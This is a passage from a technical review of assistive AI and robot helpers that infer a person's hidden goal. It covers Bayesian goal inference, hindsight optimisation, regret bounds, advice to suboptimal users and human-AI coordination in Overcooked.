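Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, then tested the harder task of eating. They had 23 able-bodied people use a two-dimensional joystick to position a fork above one of three bites of food, and included 22 of them in the analysis. Each person tried both kinds of help, as well as steering without help and a fully automatic arm that picked the bite itself.

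The predict-then-act helper was confident enough to help only 31% of the time, and it took 29.4 seconds on average to reach that confidence. By then the person had usually done the hardest part, turning the fork to point down. This helper was not significantly better than no help on success, speed or the number of mode switches. The expected-cost helper could turn the fork at once, because every bite required it. People using it were faster and more successful than with predict-then-act or no help, and eight of the 22 never had to switch modes.

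This time people preferred the expected-cost helper to predict-then-act, even though they felt less in control with it. This is probably because the task was harder, and people will give up more control when steering is tedious. They still wanted some control. The fully automatic arm was the fastest, but on average people ranked it below steering with no help (again, not significantly). One person complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". When the camera's estimate of a bite's position was slightly off, the expected-cost helper kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the person tried to correct it.

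In a third experiment, the person and the robot had different jobs. Each of the 28 participants tied ribbons round a row of four boxes while the robot, on the other side of the row, stamped the tops. A robot that copied the person's reaching motion would have put its hand on the box the person was about to wrap. The helper instead predicted which box that was and moved towards the others. With this helper, people spent less time waiting and less time in collision with the robot's arm than they did when the robot used predict-then-act or a fixed order of boxes. Results for total time were mixed, partly because the predict-then-act robot could use a better motion planner once it had chosen a box.

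### The correspondence problem

Researchers who study imitation reply that nobody ever copies exactly. If a teacher facing you raises her left arm, you can copy her by raising your own left arm or by mirroring her with your right. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002), in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, argue that every kind of imitation, by animals or machines, needs some rule for matching one body's states and actions to another's. Finding a good rule is the *correspondence problem*.

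The formal version pairs the demonstrator's states with the imitator's states, and the demonstrator's action sequences with the imitator's. Dolphins that imitate people, for example, match a person's waving forearms with their pectoral fins and a person's legs with their tail. The pairing has to be consistent, so that if the two start in matching states and carry out matching sequences, they end in matching states. It need not be one-to-one or complete, since one human movement may need several robot movements and some may have no match.

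To copy a performance, the imitator divides it into segments and looks for actions of its own that keep the total mismatch small. The result depends on how it measures mismatch. If it compares only actions, it repeats the movements whether or not they achieve anything, and if it compares only final states, it can take any route to the same end. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn illustrate this with chess pieces. A knight or a bishop can follow a queen's zigzag only roughly, and its path depends on whether the measure covers the queen's whole path or only the last square. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues apply the same idea to robots in *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*. Their system uses data captured from a human demonstrator to generate actions for robots with different bodies, and it can measure in several ways how well the effects match.

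This does work for the block-stacking robot. If the measure depends only on whether the pile is standing, and not on time, a slow stack matches a fast one. The robot can then copy the person perfectly, with a divergence of zero, by stacking slowly 95% of the time and knocking the pile over the other 5%. But whoever chooses this measure has already judged that the person cares about the pile and not about the time.

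### From human video to robot hands

The correspondence problem has proved quite tractable when researchers want a robot to make the same kinds of movement as a person. They usually use *egocentric* video, which is filmed from the person's own viewpoint. According to the survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), one approach is to describe human and robot movements in the same terms, such as the position and angle of the wrist, then calculate the joint movements that would put the robot's hand in the same place. Researchers use a small amount of robot data to align the two.

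In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on 20,854 hours of human video. They tracked 21 points on each hand and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom, respecting the limits of its joints. They then trained it on about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks in matched scenes, and finally on demonstrations of the particular task on the robot. The tasks included separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. Average success was 54% higher than without the training on human video. What the robot learned also carried over to a different robot with a three-fingered hand. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), success on four real-robot tasks rose with every increase in human video, up to 7,831 hours, while the amount of robot data stayed the same.

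The mapping may not even need to be engineered in much detail. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, treated people as one more type of robot in the training data, with only a rough alignment of hand and arm movements. They tested situations that appeared in the human recordings but not in the robot data. In the training data, for example, robots put eggs into cartons, but only people sorted them by colour. Adding the human recordings raised the robot's sorting accuracy from 57% to 78%, and its success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home from 32% to 71%. The human recordings helped only when the model had already trained on a wide variety of robot data.

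Fine movements are still a problem. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human data a hundredfold. The models got better at predicting where a robot's wrist should go, with errors falling by 10% to 20%, but showed no consistent improvement on wrist rotation or fingertip position. Yuan and colleagues suspect this is due to tracking errors in the video and differences in how human and robot fingers must adjust to keep hold of an object. In *EgoScale*, predictions of hand movements improved steadily with more video, but the results don't necessarily conflict, because Zheng and colleagues tested their predictions on human hands and Yuan and colleagues tested theirs on robots. In *EgoStudy*'s simulated kitchen tasks, success rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one type of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for another. That is 13 or 14 more successes in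 240 trials, few enough that chance could account for some of the gain.

Kareer and colleagues also couldn't map the opening and closing of the gripper, because it is hard to tell from video how far open a hand is while it holds something. They left this action out of the human data, and the robot learned it from other robots. When the task was clearing a table, training on human data alone scored 25%, compared with 65% for data from the robot itself.

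Better tracking might fix the gripper, since a hand and a gripper can both close on an egg, but it would not help the folder predictor, because nothing in the recordings corresponds to choosing three folders to display. A mapping could turn the person's clicks into clicks by the machine, but the resulting program would open folders by itself and still have to find out which one the person wants. Another option is to record and copy a human helper, such as a doorman or a secretary who lays out files for the boss. That is reasonable where such people exist, but nobody has the job of picking three folders after each of a colleague's clicks.

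Some useful actions would be missing from the person's recordings even if the robot had an identical body. When the helper with the fork doesn't know which bite the person wants, it chooses a motion that makes progress towards all three. The person never has to make that choice, because they know which bite they want and move towards it.

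## How does a helper use a model of the person's policy?

To find an action that suits several possible goals, a helper needs to know how likely each goal is and how useful each action would be if that goal were the real one. In the hidden-goal decision process of Fern and colleagues, the helper works out both with its model of the person's policy. It infers how likely each goal is from what the person has done so far, and it works out how useful an action would be under each goal by predicting what the person would do next.

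### The parts of the model

The process has nine parts, and the door game is a simple case of it:

| Part | Meaning | In the door game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | the states | 49 rooms × 5 door positions |
| G | the possible goals | wood, food, gold |
| A | the person's actions | open a door, step, pick up |
| A′ | the helper's actions | open a door, no-op |
| T | the probability of each next state after an action | doors shut after one time-step |
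| R | the reward for each action | −1 when the person opens a door |
| π | the person's policy | how this player moves for each goal |
| I_S | the probability of each starting state | always the centre room |
| I_G | the probability of each goal | how often each object comes up |

Each round begins with a state drawn from I_S and a goal drawn from I_G, and ends when the person or the helper reaches the goal or time runs out. The helper tries to maximize the expected total reward. T and R depend on both players' actions, so the helper has to know how its own actions change the state.

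The person's policy depends only on the current state and the goal, not on what the helper believes. It can still respond to what the helper has done, because the results, such as a door the helper opened, are part of the state. *AssistanceZero* (2025) relies on the fact that whenever the person's policy is held fixed, finding the helper's *best response*, the policy that works best with the person's, becomes a single-agent planning problem.

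The goal stays the same throughout a round, so the problem amounts to several ordinary planning problems on the same set of states, one for each goal. The helper faces one of these problems but doesn't know which.

### From actions to goals

The helper starts each round with the probabilities in I_G. Whenever the person takes action a in state s, it applies Bayes' rule:

P(g | history, a) ∝ P(g | history) × π(a | s, g)

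Goals that made the person's action likely gain probability, and goals that made it unlikely lose some. Only the person's actions change these probabilities. If the helper can see only where the person ended up, it adds the probabilities of all the actions that could have taken them there.

The update changes the helper's beliefs about the goal only if the person's policy differs between goals. If someone always leaves by the north door, whatever they want, the helper learns nothing about their goal from that. But an inefficient habit can be very informative. If a player takes the northern detour only for gold, their first step north identifies the goal, whereas a step along the efficient route might also have led to the food.

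*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a construction task in which the robot cannot see the structure the person wants to build. Here too, the robot needs a model of how the person would act for each possible structure before it can update its belief about which one they want.

### From goals to actions

Next, the helper plans for each goal separately, assuming that goal is the real one. Nothing is hidden under this assumption, so the helper can use ordinary planning methods. In each step of the plan, the helper acts and the state changes, then the person takes an action drawn from π(a | s, g) and the state changes again. The helper treats the person's action as part of how the world responds, so opening a door, for example, is worthwhile only if the person is likely to go through it.

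Solving this problem gives Q_g(s, a′), the expected total reward if the helper takes action a′ now and acts as well as possible for goal g afterwards. The helper then averages over the goals:

H(s, a′) = Σ P(g | history) × Q_g(s, a′)

The helper takes the action with the highest average score. The robot arm with the fork used the same kind of average, but of costs, so it took the action with the lowest. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) also uses this average, for a helper that follows instructions and infers both the person's goal and their plan.

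This is hindsight optimisation again, which assumes the goal will be known at the next step. Javdani and colleagues show that this assumption means the method finds the best plan for each goal and then averages, when it should average over the goals before finding the best plan. The result is never too pessimistic, but it is too optimistic whenever the uncertainty lasts.

The score therefore assigns no value to a question such as "Is it gold?", even if answering would take the person very little effort. Where questions matter, Fern and colleagues suggest that the helper simulate a few moves by each side, including how its own beliefs would change, and apply the score H only at the end.

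The helper also scores the option of doing nothing. If it chooses this, the person moves unaided, and the helper can choose again on its next turn with better information. It should therefore act only if it expects a better result than it would get by waiting. Doing nothing often scores highest when the goals are about equally likely and an action that helps with one would get in the way of another. The designer can also make the helper wait more often by penalizing assistance, as *More Than Irrational* (2025) does to account for the person's mental load and the computation involved.

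### When to open the door

Suppose a player wants either wood or food, with equal probability. In every room they step east with probability 0.8 if they want wood and 0.3 if they want food. The helper sees one step east. The probability of wood rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73,

and the probability that the next step is also east is

0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.3 = 0.66.

In the original game, opening a wrong door does no harm, so the helper should always open a door. In a modified game, opening a wrong door sets the player back c units, perhaps because they have to shut it before they can open another, while opening the right door still saves them one unit. To keep the calculation short, we look only one step ahead and assume that an open door doesn't lead players to change direction.

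If the player wants wood, opening the east door is worth 0.8 − 0.2c more than doing nothing. If they want food, it is worth 0.3 − 0.7c more. The helper weights these by its beliefs:

0.73 × (0.8 − 0.2c) + 0.27 × (0.3 − 0.7c) = 0.66 − 0.34c

This is positive as long as c is below about 1.97. The policy model has come in twice. The figures 0.8 and 0.3 first turned a step east into a belief about wood, and then turned that belief into a prediction about the next door. The threshold moves as the helper sees more:

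| What the helper has seen | Probability of wood | Next step is east | Open the east door if c is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.22 |
| One step east | 0.73 | 0.66 | 1.97 |
| Two steps east | 0.88 | 0.74 | 2.82 |
| One step in another direction | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

If the penalty for opening a wrong door is 1, the helper can open the east door at the start of the round. If the penalty is 2, the helper should wait until it has seen the person take two steps east. This caution follows from the penalties and the predictions, so nobody has to program it separately or choose a confidence threshold for helping.

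### Where the policy model comes from

So far the helper has been given π, but a real helper knows nothing about a new person's habits. It could count how often the person takes each action in each state for each goal, since the object they pick up at the end of a round reveals what they wanted. The counts would eventually be accurate, but collecting them is slow. With three goals, the door game has 245 × 3 = 735 combinations of state and goal, and a player may never visit many of them.

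Fern and colleagues therefore begin with a guess that people are nearly rational. They solve the game as if there were no helper, which gives Q(a, s, g), the expected total reward if the person takes action a and plays perfectly afterwards. They then turn these values into probabilities with a *Boltzmann distribution*:

π̂(a | s, g) = exp(K × Q(a, s, g)) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The constant K sets how rational the person is assumed to be. When K is zero, every action is equally likely, and when K is very large, the person nearly always takes the best one.

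The player who takes the northern route to gold goes through two more doors than necessary. If only the north and east doors are worth considering and K is 1, the starting guess makes east e², or about 7.4, times as likely as north. That is 88% east and 12% north, which is badly wrong about this player.

The helper corrects the guess with a *Dirichlet prior*, which treats it as though it were a number of earlier observations. If α₀ is that number, n(s, g) is how often the helper has seen the person in state s with goal g, and n(a, s, g) is how often they then took action a, the new estimate is

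π(a | s, g) = (α₀ × π̂(a | s, g) + n(a, s, g)) / (α₀ + n(s, g)).

With α₀ set to 10, the initial guess counts as much as observing 8.8 steps east and 1.2 steps north. If the player goes north eight times in ten, the estimated probability of north rises from 12% to 57% after twenty observations and to 74% after a hundred. A larger α₀ would make the helper slower to learn an odd habit, but less likely to mistake a few slips for a habit.

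The helper also counts how often each goal comes up, starting from equal probabilities. It updates its model at the end of each round, once it knows what the goal was.

The near-rational guess is still common. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, use it with the same Bayesian update for a robot arm that a person steers. Their Q rewards joystick movements that bring the hand closer to the target and penalizes effort. They set the parameters manually but note that a designer could learn them from demonstrations. The guess seems reasonable for tasks that are tedious but not difficult, such as finding a folder. It is harder to defend when the person needs help because they don't know what to do.

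### Why exact planning is hard

The helper would not need the averaged score if it could solve the whole problem exactly. Fern and Tadepalli prove that solving it exactly is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, and nobody knows an efficient method for solving one.

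The proof turns a logic problem into a helping problem. One example is the statement "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)", where x and y can each be true or false. It is true because y can always be the opposite of x. In the corresponding helping problem, each bracket is a possible goal. The person secretly picks one bracket and sets x by tossing a coin. The helper sees x, sets y, and earns a reward of 1 if the secret bracket is true. The helper can guarantee the reward by always setting y to the opposite of x.

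If the helper had to set y before seeing x, either choice could fail. Setting y to true, for instance, fails when the coin makes x true and the person has picked the second bracket, so the expected reward is 3/4. In general, the helper can expect a full reward exactly when the logical statement is true. A fast way to compute the helper's best expected reward would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether long statements of this kind are true, a problem known to be PSPACE-complete.

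The world in this construction is predictable, and all the randomness comes from the person. This randomness alone makes hidden-goal problems as hard in the worst case as partially observable problems in general. But Fern and Tadepalli call these cases pathological, because the person acts the same way whatever the goal, so the helper learns nothing about the goal until it is too late. Helping is much easier when the person's actions reveal the goal, as when they walk towards the thing they want.

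### When help can be ignored

To find out how much easier, Fern and Tadepalli define a narrower model, the *helper-action* decision process. Each of the person's actions has a matching offer of help. In every state, the person finds some set of actions acceptable for their goal. If the offer matches an acceptable action, the person takes it and gains one unit of reward. If it doesn't, they take some other acceptable action and lose nothing. The folder predictor fits this model, and so does the door game, since a player can walk past a wrong door. The kitchen game does not, because somebody has to put a wrong ingredient back.

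The person would accept every offer from a helper that knew the goal. Any other helper's *regret* is how much less reward it earns than that helper, which here equals the number of offers the person refuses.

Exact planning is still PSPACE-complete if the world is partly random, but a rule that never looks ahead does well. The helper keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the person has done. At each step, it offers the action acceptable for the largest share of the remaining goals, weighted by their initial probabilities.

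The proof that this works relies on every refusal removing at least half of the remaining probability. If the offer suited goals holding at least half of that probability, the refusal rules out all those goals, because a person with any of them would have accepted. If the offer suited goals holding less than half, the action the person took instead also suits goals holding less than half, since otherwise the helper would have offered that action. The person's action then rules out the goals it doesn't suit, which hold more than half of the probability.

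After n refusals, then, at most (1/2)ⁿ of the original probability is left. The real goal is never ruled out, so its own probability P(g) must still fit within what is left. This gives

n ≤ log₂(1 / P(g)).

Averaged over the goals, the right-hand side becomes

Σ P(g) × log₂(1 / P(g)),

which is the *entropy* of the goal distribution, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits. It is never more than log₂ of the number of goals. With eight equally likely goals the person refuses at most three offers. If there are four goals with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the average is at most 1.75. The length of the task doesn't appear, so with eight goals the limit is three refusals whether the round takes ten steps or a thousand.

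Fern and Tadepalli find the result satisfying because the entropy is also roughly the amount of information the person would need to send to tell the helper their goal directly. The result cannot be improved by much. If a route forks in two at every step and ends at one of several equally likely goals, any helper will guess wrong at half the forks on average, so its expected regret is half of log₂ of the number of goals.

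The rule can still work if the helper misjudges how common the goals are, but the limit rises by the KL divergence of the real distribution from the assumed one. If the helper treats all goals as equally likely, the number of refusals in a round never exceeds log₂ of the number of goals, whatever the real distribution.

The short-sighted rule maximizes expected reward when the person has exactly one acceptable action in each state, because an offer then can't change where the person goes next. Planning ahead can matter when several routes are acceptable, because an offer influences which one the person takes and therefore what the helper learns. Fern and Tadepalli show a layout of the door game in which a helper that opens the right door first will face at most one refusal, while opening a different door first can lead to two.

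The theorem assumes the person is competent. If they take an action that is unacceptable for their real goal, the rule permanently eliminates that goal. The full Bayesian update keeps the goal possible as long as the policy model gives every action some probability, as the Boltzmann guess does. The mistake then makes the real goal less likely, but its probability can rise again.

### Doors and dishes

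The door game tests the method in a setting where, in theory, it should do well. The two versions of the helper estimated the value of opening a door differently. The version that saved 55% used *rollouts*. It simulated opening each possible door, used its latest model of the player's policy to play out the rest of the round without further help, and averaged the player's costs. The version that saved 51% planned with its initial guess that the player was near-rational and never replanned as it learned more.

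Fern and colleagues suggest that the more accurate model may explain the difference. But four percentage points is a small difference with twelve players, and individual players' savings in the 2006 version of the study ranged from 39% to 63%. Replanning with a player's learned habits seems to have added at most a little to what the starting guess achieved.

Searching further ahead also helped in tests with simulated players. The saving rose from 54% without a search to 62% with the deepest one, but the time to choose each action rose from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. The simulated players followed the same policy that the helper used for planning, so the helper's predictions were unusually good. Real players would probably have gained less.

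In the kitchen game, the same number of students cooked from a list of eight recipes. Six ingredients stood on two shelves behind doors, and only one door could be open at a time. The player had to fetch the right ingredients, pour them into a bowl, and then mix, heat or bake them as the recipe required. Each action except pouring carried a penalty of one unit. The helper could take several actions in a row and handed the turn back when doing nothing (a no-op) looked best.

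This game was too large for the helper to revise its model after every dish, so both versions used the near-rational guess throughout. The helper with rollouts cut the number of actions from 3,188 to 1,175, an average saving of 64%, while the helper without them cut it from 3,175 to 1,458, a saving of 54%. The helper with rollouts was more willing to act while unsure of the recipe, whereas the other tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the rest.

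In an earlier kitchen with seven recipes, both methods had saved only about 40%. Most of those recipes shared ingredients, so the helper could infer little about the dish from the player's first few actions. Wrong guesses also made extra work for the player. If three recipes are equally likely and each needs a different ingredient next, fetching one of the three saves the player an action a third of the time, but the other two thirds of the time the player has to use an action to put it back. On average this loses a third of an action, so the helper does nothing.

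As in the door game, the baseline is the best possible unassisted play, and the researchers assigned the goals. The students also had simple recipes. The near-rational guess should do well under those conditions, and the kitchen result is good evidence that it can, since nothing in that helper's model was specific to the person it was helping. Neither game tests how well the method works with people who are confused or keep changing their plans.

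### Limits of the model

The helper needs a complete list of goals before it starts. If it knows eight recipes and someone cooks a ninth, it will divide its belief among the eight. It may still fetch a useful ingredient, but it can never conclude that none of the recipes fits. Fern and colleagues see no obvious way to learn the list from observation, because the helper sees states and actions but not goals. Recent work often starts with such a list too. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) gives its robot a set of candidate goals and several possible policies for each, so people can pursue the same goal in different ways. It also assumes that people don't switch goals halfway.

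When people do switch goals, their earlier actions still count as evidence for the old one. In the wood and food example, five steps east make wood about 135 times as likely as food. If the player then decides to get food, they must take four steps in a row in other directions before the helper considers food more likely. In a paper on the model's open problems, Fern and colleagues suggest representing changes of mind explicitly, so that the helper could recognise one from a few actions.

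That paper uses the example of a cook who doesn't know where the ingredients are to illustrate another difficulty. The cook opens one cupboard after another, and the helper treats each opened door as evidence about the dish. The search is sensible given what the cook knows, but it isn't the best way to make any dish. To interpret it correctly, the helper would have to track what the cook believes as well as what they want.

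The world must also be small enough for the helper to plan in. The earlier kitchen had about 140,000 states, which was too many for the researchers to solve without approximations, and the number grows exponentially with the number of ingredients. The near-rational guess also requires planning, because the helper must work out what a rational person would do before it can assume that this person does something similar.

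Finally, the model assumes that the person acts without considering how the helper will interpret their actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that this assumption can make a helper impossible to correct, even by a person who never makes a mistake. In their example, a person and a robot are building a shape out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person will add one more, then the robot will add another. The person wants either a shape that needs both new blocks at the side or an L, which needs one at the side and one on top.

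A person who wants the first shape has to put their block at the side. Someone who wants the L could equally well start at the side or on top, so the robot expects them to choose the side half the time. If b is the robot's initial probability for the first shape, then after seeing a block at the side it becomes

b / (b + (1 − b) × 1/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

This is below one half whenever b is below one third. If the robot starts at 25%, the person's block raises the probability to only 40%, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the L. The person would have done no better by starting on top, since only an L can follow from that. Assuming the person is more rational doesn't help, because the formula already assumes they never choose a bad move. The robot misreads them because it expects a person who wants the L to pick between the two starting moves at random, without considering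 which one would make their goal clear.

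## If the helper already knows the goal, why must it still predict the person?

Suppose a player in the door game announces that they want gold. The helper no longer has to infer the goal, but it still has to choose a door, and the best choice depends on the route this player will take. If they are about to take the northern route, opening the east door doesn't help them. Although opening the wrong door does no harm in this game, in other tasks help that suits the goal but not the person can leave them worse off than no help.

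### A shortcut with two turnings

Imagine a navigation program that knows for certain that a driver is going to the station. The driver's usual route takes 30 minutes. A shortcut takes 20, but it has two turnings, and the second is easy to miss. A driver who takes the first turning and misses the second gets stuck on a ring road and arrives after 50 minutes. If p is the probability that they make the second turning, sending them down the first gives an expected journey of

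20p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 30p minutes.

This is faster on average than the usual route only if p is above two thirds. A driver who makes the second turning half the time will take 35 minutes on average, five more than if the program had suggested nothing. The program can't work out p from the map or the destination, because p depends on the driver.

Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give a general model of this problem. At each step the helper suggests an action. The person accepts it with probability α and otherwise follows their own policy, so their actual behaviour is the mixture

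α × π_sup(a | s) + (1 − α) × π_u(a | s),

where π_sup is the helper's policy for making suggestions and π_u is the person's own policy.

The paper's example has two steps. Going left at the first step ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. The best plan is to go right twice. An inexperienced person working alone always goes left at the first step and earns 0.5. If they reached the second choice, they would pick at random.

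Now suppose the helper suggests going right both times. With probability 1 − α, the person ignores the first suggestion and earns 0.5. With probability α, they go right and face the second choice. They accept the second suggestion with probability α and earn 1. Otherwise, they pick at random and earn nothing on average. The expected reward is (1 − α)/2 + α².

| Chance of accepting each suggestion | Expected reward when the helper suggests the best plan |
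| --- | --- |
| 0 (no help) | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

A person who accepts some suggestions, but fewer than half, does worse with this advice than without it. Going right gives up a guaranteed 0.5 for a second step worth α on average, so the helper should suggest going left when α is below 0.5.

Dieckow and Murena treat the person as part of the environment, as Fern and colleagues did, to find good advice in larger problems. The person follows a suggestion with probability α and otherwise follows their own policy. The helper looks for the best plan in this modified problem. If its α and its model of the person's policy are correct, its advice never leaves the person worse off on average than they would be alone.

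Dieckow and Murena have so far tested this only on simulated people crossing a grid, who were attracted to some landmarks and repelled by others. Over 20 random sets of preferences, advice planned around the person earned more than advice planned around the task alone, especially when the person seldom accepted it. The helper did the most damage when it greatly overestimated how often the person would accept its advice. A helper that had to learn the person's habits and acceptance rate from scratch did as well as one that knew them from the start, on a map with strongly repellent areas and acceptance rates up to 0.3.

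An earlier paper with nearly the same model, *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022), shows that the damage has no upper limit. In its example, a plan earns a one-off bonus of 0.1 by passing through an unfamiliar state, such as a treatment that a doctor isn't used to prescribing. A doctor who follows the advice into that state and then falls back on old habits loses 1 in every later period instead of gaining 1. If each period counts half as much as the one before, the doctor must follow more than 95% of the advice for it to be better than no advice. If each period counts 99% as much, the threshold rises to about 99.95%.

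People reject a lot of advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode a program's recommendations 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8%. They also cite a case in which predicting rejections helped. In Alibaba's warehouses, a program recommended a box size for each order. Researchers identified the recommendations that workers would probably overrule and changed them, which cut rejections by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

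### Partners in a kitchen

Prediction also matters when the helper and the person act side by side. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studied this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, for a shared reward of 20 points. Both cooks know the goal, but neither knows what the other will do next.

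At the time, researchers usually trained game-playing agents by *self-play*, where an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. This works well in competitive games, because an opponent who plays worse than expected is easier to beat. In a cooperative game, a partner who plays worse than expected lowers the reward both players share. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an agent that aims for a joint reward of 8 because it expects its partner to play perfectly, but the pair get only 1 when the partner makes the wrong move.

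They recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens, with about 16 usable games per kitchen, and used behaviour cloning to model a human player. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to score as highly as possible with this clone as its partner, which makes the agent approximately a best response to the clone. For comparison, they trained some agents by self-play and others in a small population of agents that played with one another. They also tested the clone itself as a partner.

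The first tests used a simulated person, a second clone trained on separate recordings. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the simulated person they struggled to match even the plain clone. The best-response agent generally did better than both the self-play agents and the plain clone. Reinforcement learning had used a policy model learned by imitation to find a different policy for the helper.

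Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The best-response agent scored higher than its two rivals in three kitchens and about the same as the better rival in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant over both self-play (p = 0.01) and the population (p < 0.01). But this analysis excludes 41 games, many because the person seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooperating. With those games included, the advantage over self-play is just short of significant (p = 0.06). The plain clone did not play with real people, so its ranking is based only on simulation.

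The gap was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people learn to work around an agent's habits. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot and would wait for the person to deliver a soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one. The best-response agent used both pots. In the two kitchens where the clone was a poor model of people, the best-response agent had no clear advantage.

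### Predicting partners without recordings of people

Another possible explanation for these results is that the clone, which is more erratic than a self-play agent, simply prepares the helper for more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but suggested that self-play might work much better if one agent had to learn many kitchens.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes an agent that trained with copies of itself in a huge range of computer-generated kitchens. It cooperated better with unfamiliar partners, including people, than agents trained with a variety of partners. A helper therefore doesn't need recordings of people to work well with them.

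A helper that knows the goal still benefits from predicting the person. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained several such agents and used them, at various stages of their training, as partners for a new agent. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does. In games with 73 people in two kitchens it had never seen, it scored significantly higher than all five alternatives, including the agent trained only on varied kitchens. Without the prediction task, the agent did worse with unfamiliar AI partners.

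The agent predicted people's movements better than chance and adjusted to its partner's skill. With a skilled partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to add another. With a weak partner, it took its onion to a different pot, which that onion would fill, so that at least one soup got started.

Self-play agents often can't make this kind of adjustment. *PopGen* (2026) describes a partner that plates and serves soup but never fetches an onion. A self-play agent paired with it put no onions in the pot, because it had learned to do the plating. An agent trained to work with more varied partners added about five onions per game.

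Ordinary self-play also produces private signals. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that in a harder version of the game, agents put an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal to each other, which left unfamiliar partners stalling or delivering the wrong dish. No method tested at the time solved this version. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) later asked language models to write cooking programs that would work with unknown partners. Across six kitchens, ordinary self-play agents averaged between 145 and 195 points with their own copies, but between −81 and 40 with agents from other training runs. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged between 130 and 218 with programs the same model had written independently. The programs modelled their partners' behaviour and changed their own when a partner broke an established pattern. Chirra and colleagues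 did not test these kitchens with people.

Knowing the official goal may not be enough with people either. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup. A helper trained with varied partners had learned how to score points, but it did not adapt to what this player was doing. It kept adding onions, which made the soup worthless.

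### Advice to a biased person

A helper that doesn't know the goal has to learn both what the person wants and what mistakes they tend to make, and the same behaviour can be evidence about either. A bakery may run out of croissants because the owner hates having stock left over, or because they underestimate demand. An owner who hates leftovers may already be making the right number, while one who underestimates demand should bake more but may not believe that.

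De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, built a helper that learns both at once while giving advice. In their model, the person first picks an action by the near-rational rule that Fern and colleagues used, but values each action according to their own, possibly mistaken, view of the problem. They then compare it with the suggested action a′ and switch with probability

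P(switch from a to a′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (Q̂(a′) − Q̂(a)))),

where Q̂ is the value the person thinks an action has and β measures how reliably they choose the better option. If β is 1, they accept advice that looks 2 units better than their own choice 88% of the time, and advice that looks 2 units worse 12% of the time. The helper predicts how the person will see each suggestion, then learns about their aims and biases from what they do.

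One test was a simulated business that made three products over 50 periods. The simulated owners planned with a single guess about demand, which was too high for some and too low for others. De Peuter and Kaski compared advice with several kinds of automation, in which the helper makes decisions itself:

| Arrangement | Mean total reward |
| --- | --- |
| Person alone | 123.7 |
| Helper decides, but hands over to the person when unsure | 163.1 |
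| Helper watches ten decisions, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Helper can either advise or decide | 175.0 |
| Helper only advises | 185.5 |
| Helper knows the person's true reward and decides everything | 187.6 |

Advice did almost as well as a helper that knew exactly what the person wanted, but the person had to make all 50 decisions. If the person had time for only a few, letting the helper decide worked better.

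The other test was planning a day trip from 100 sights. About half the simulated people had an *anchoring bias* and would not add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. Once the person had made 18 choices, advice produced better trips than every form of automation in the comparison. When the helper could also change the plan directly, advice did so after eight choices. In both tests, a helper that inferred the person's bias did better than helpers that assumed everyone had the same bias or none.

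The advising helper was only slightly better at working out what people wanted. De Peuter and Kaski think its main advantage was that people could reject its mistakes, whereas an automated mistake took effect immediately. This depends on people recognising bad advice, and some biases would make them accept it. The simulated people followed the same decision model the helper used to predict them, so real people would probably be harder to advise. The method assumes that people know what they want even if they can't describe it, so it doesn't suit people who are still finding out what they want.

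### Proposals that take work to check

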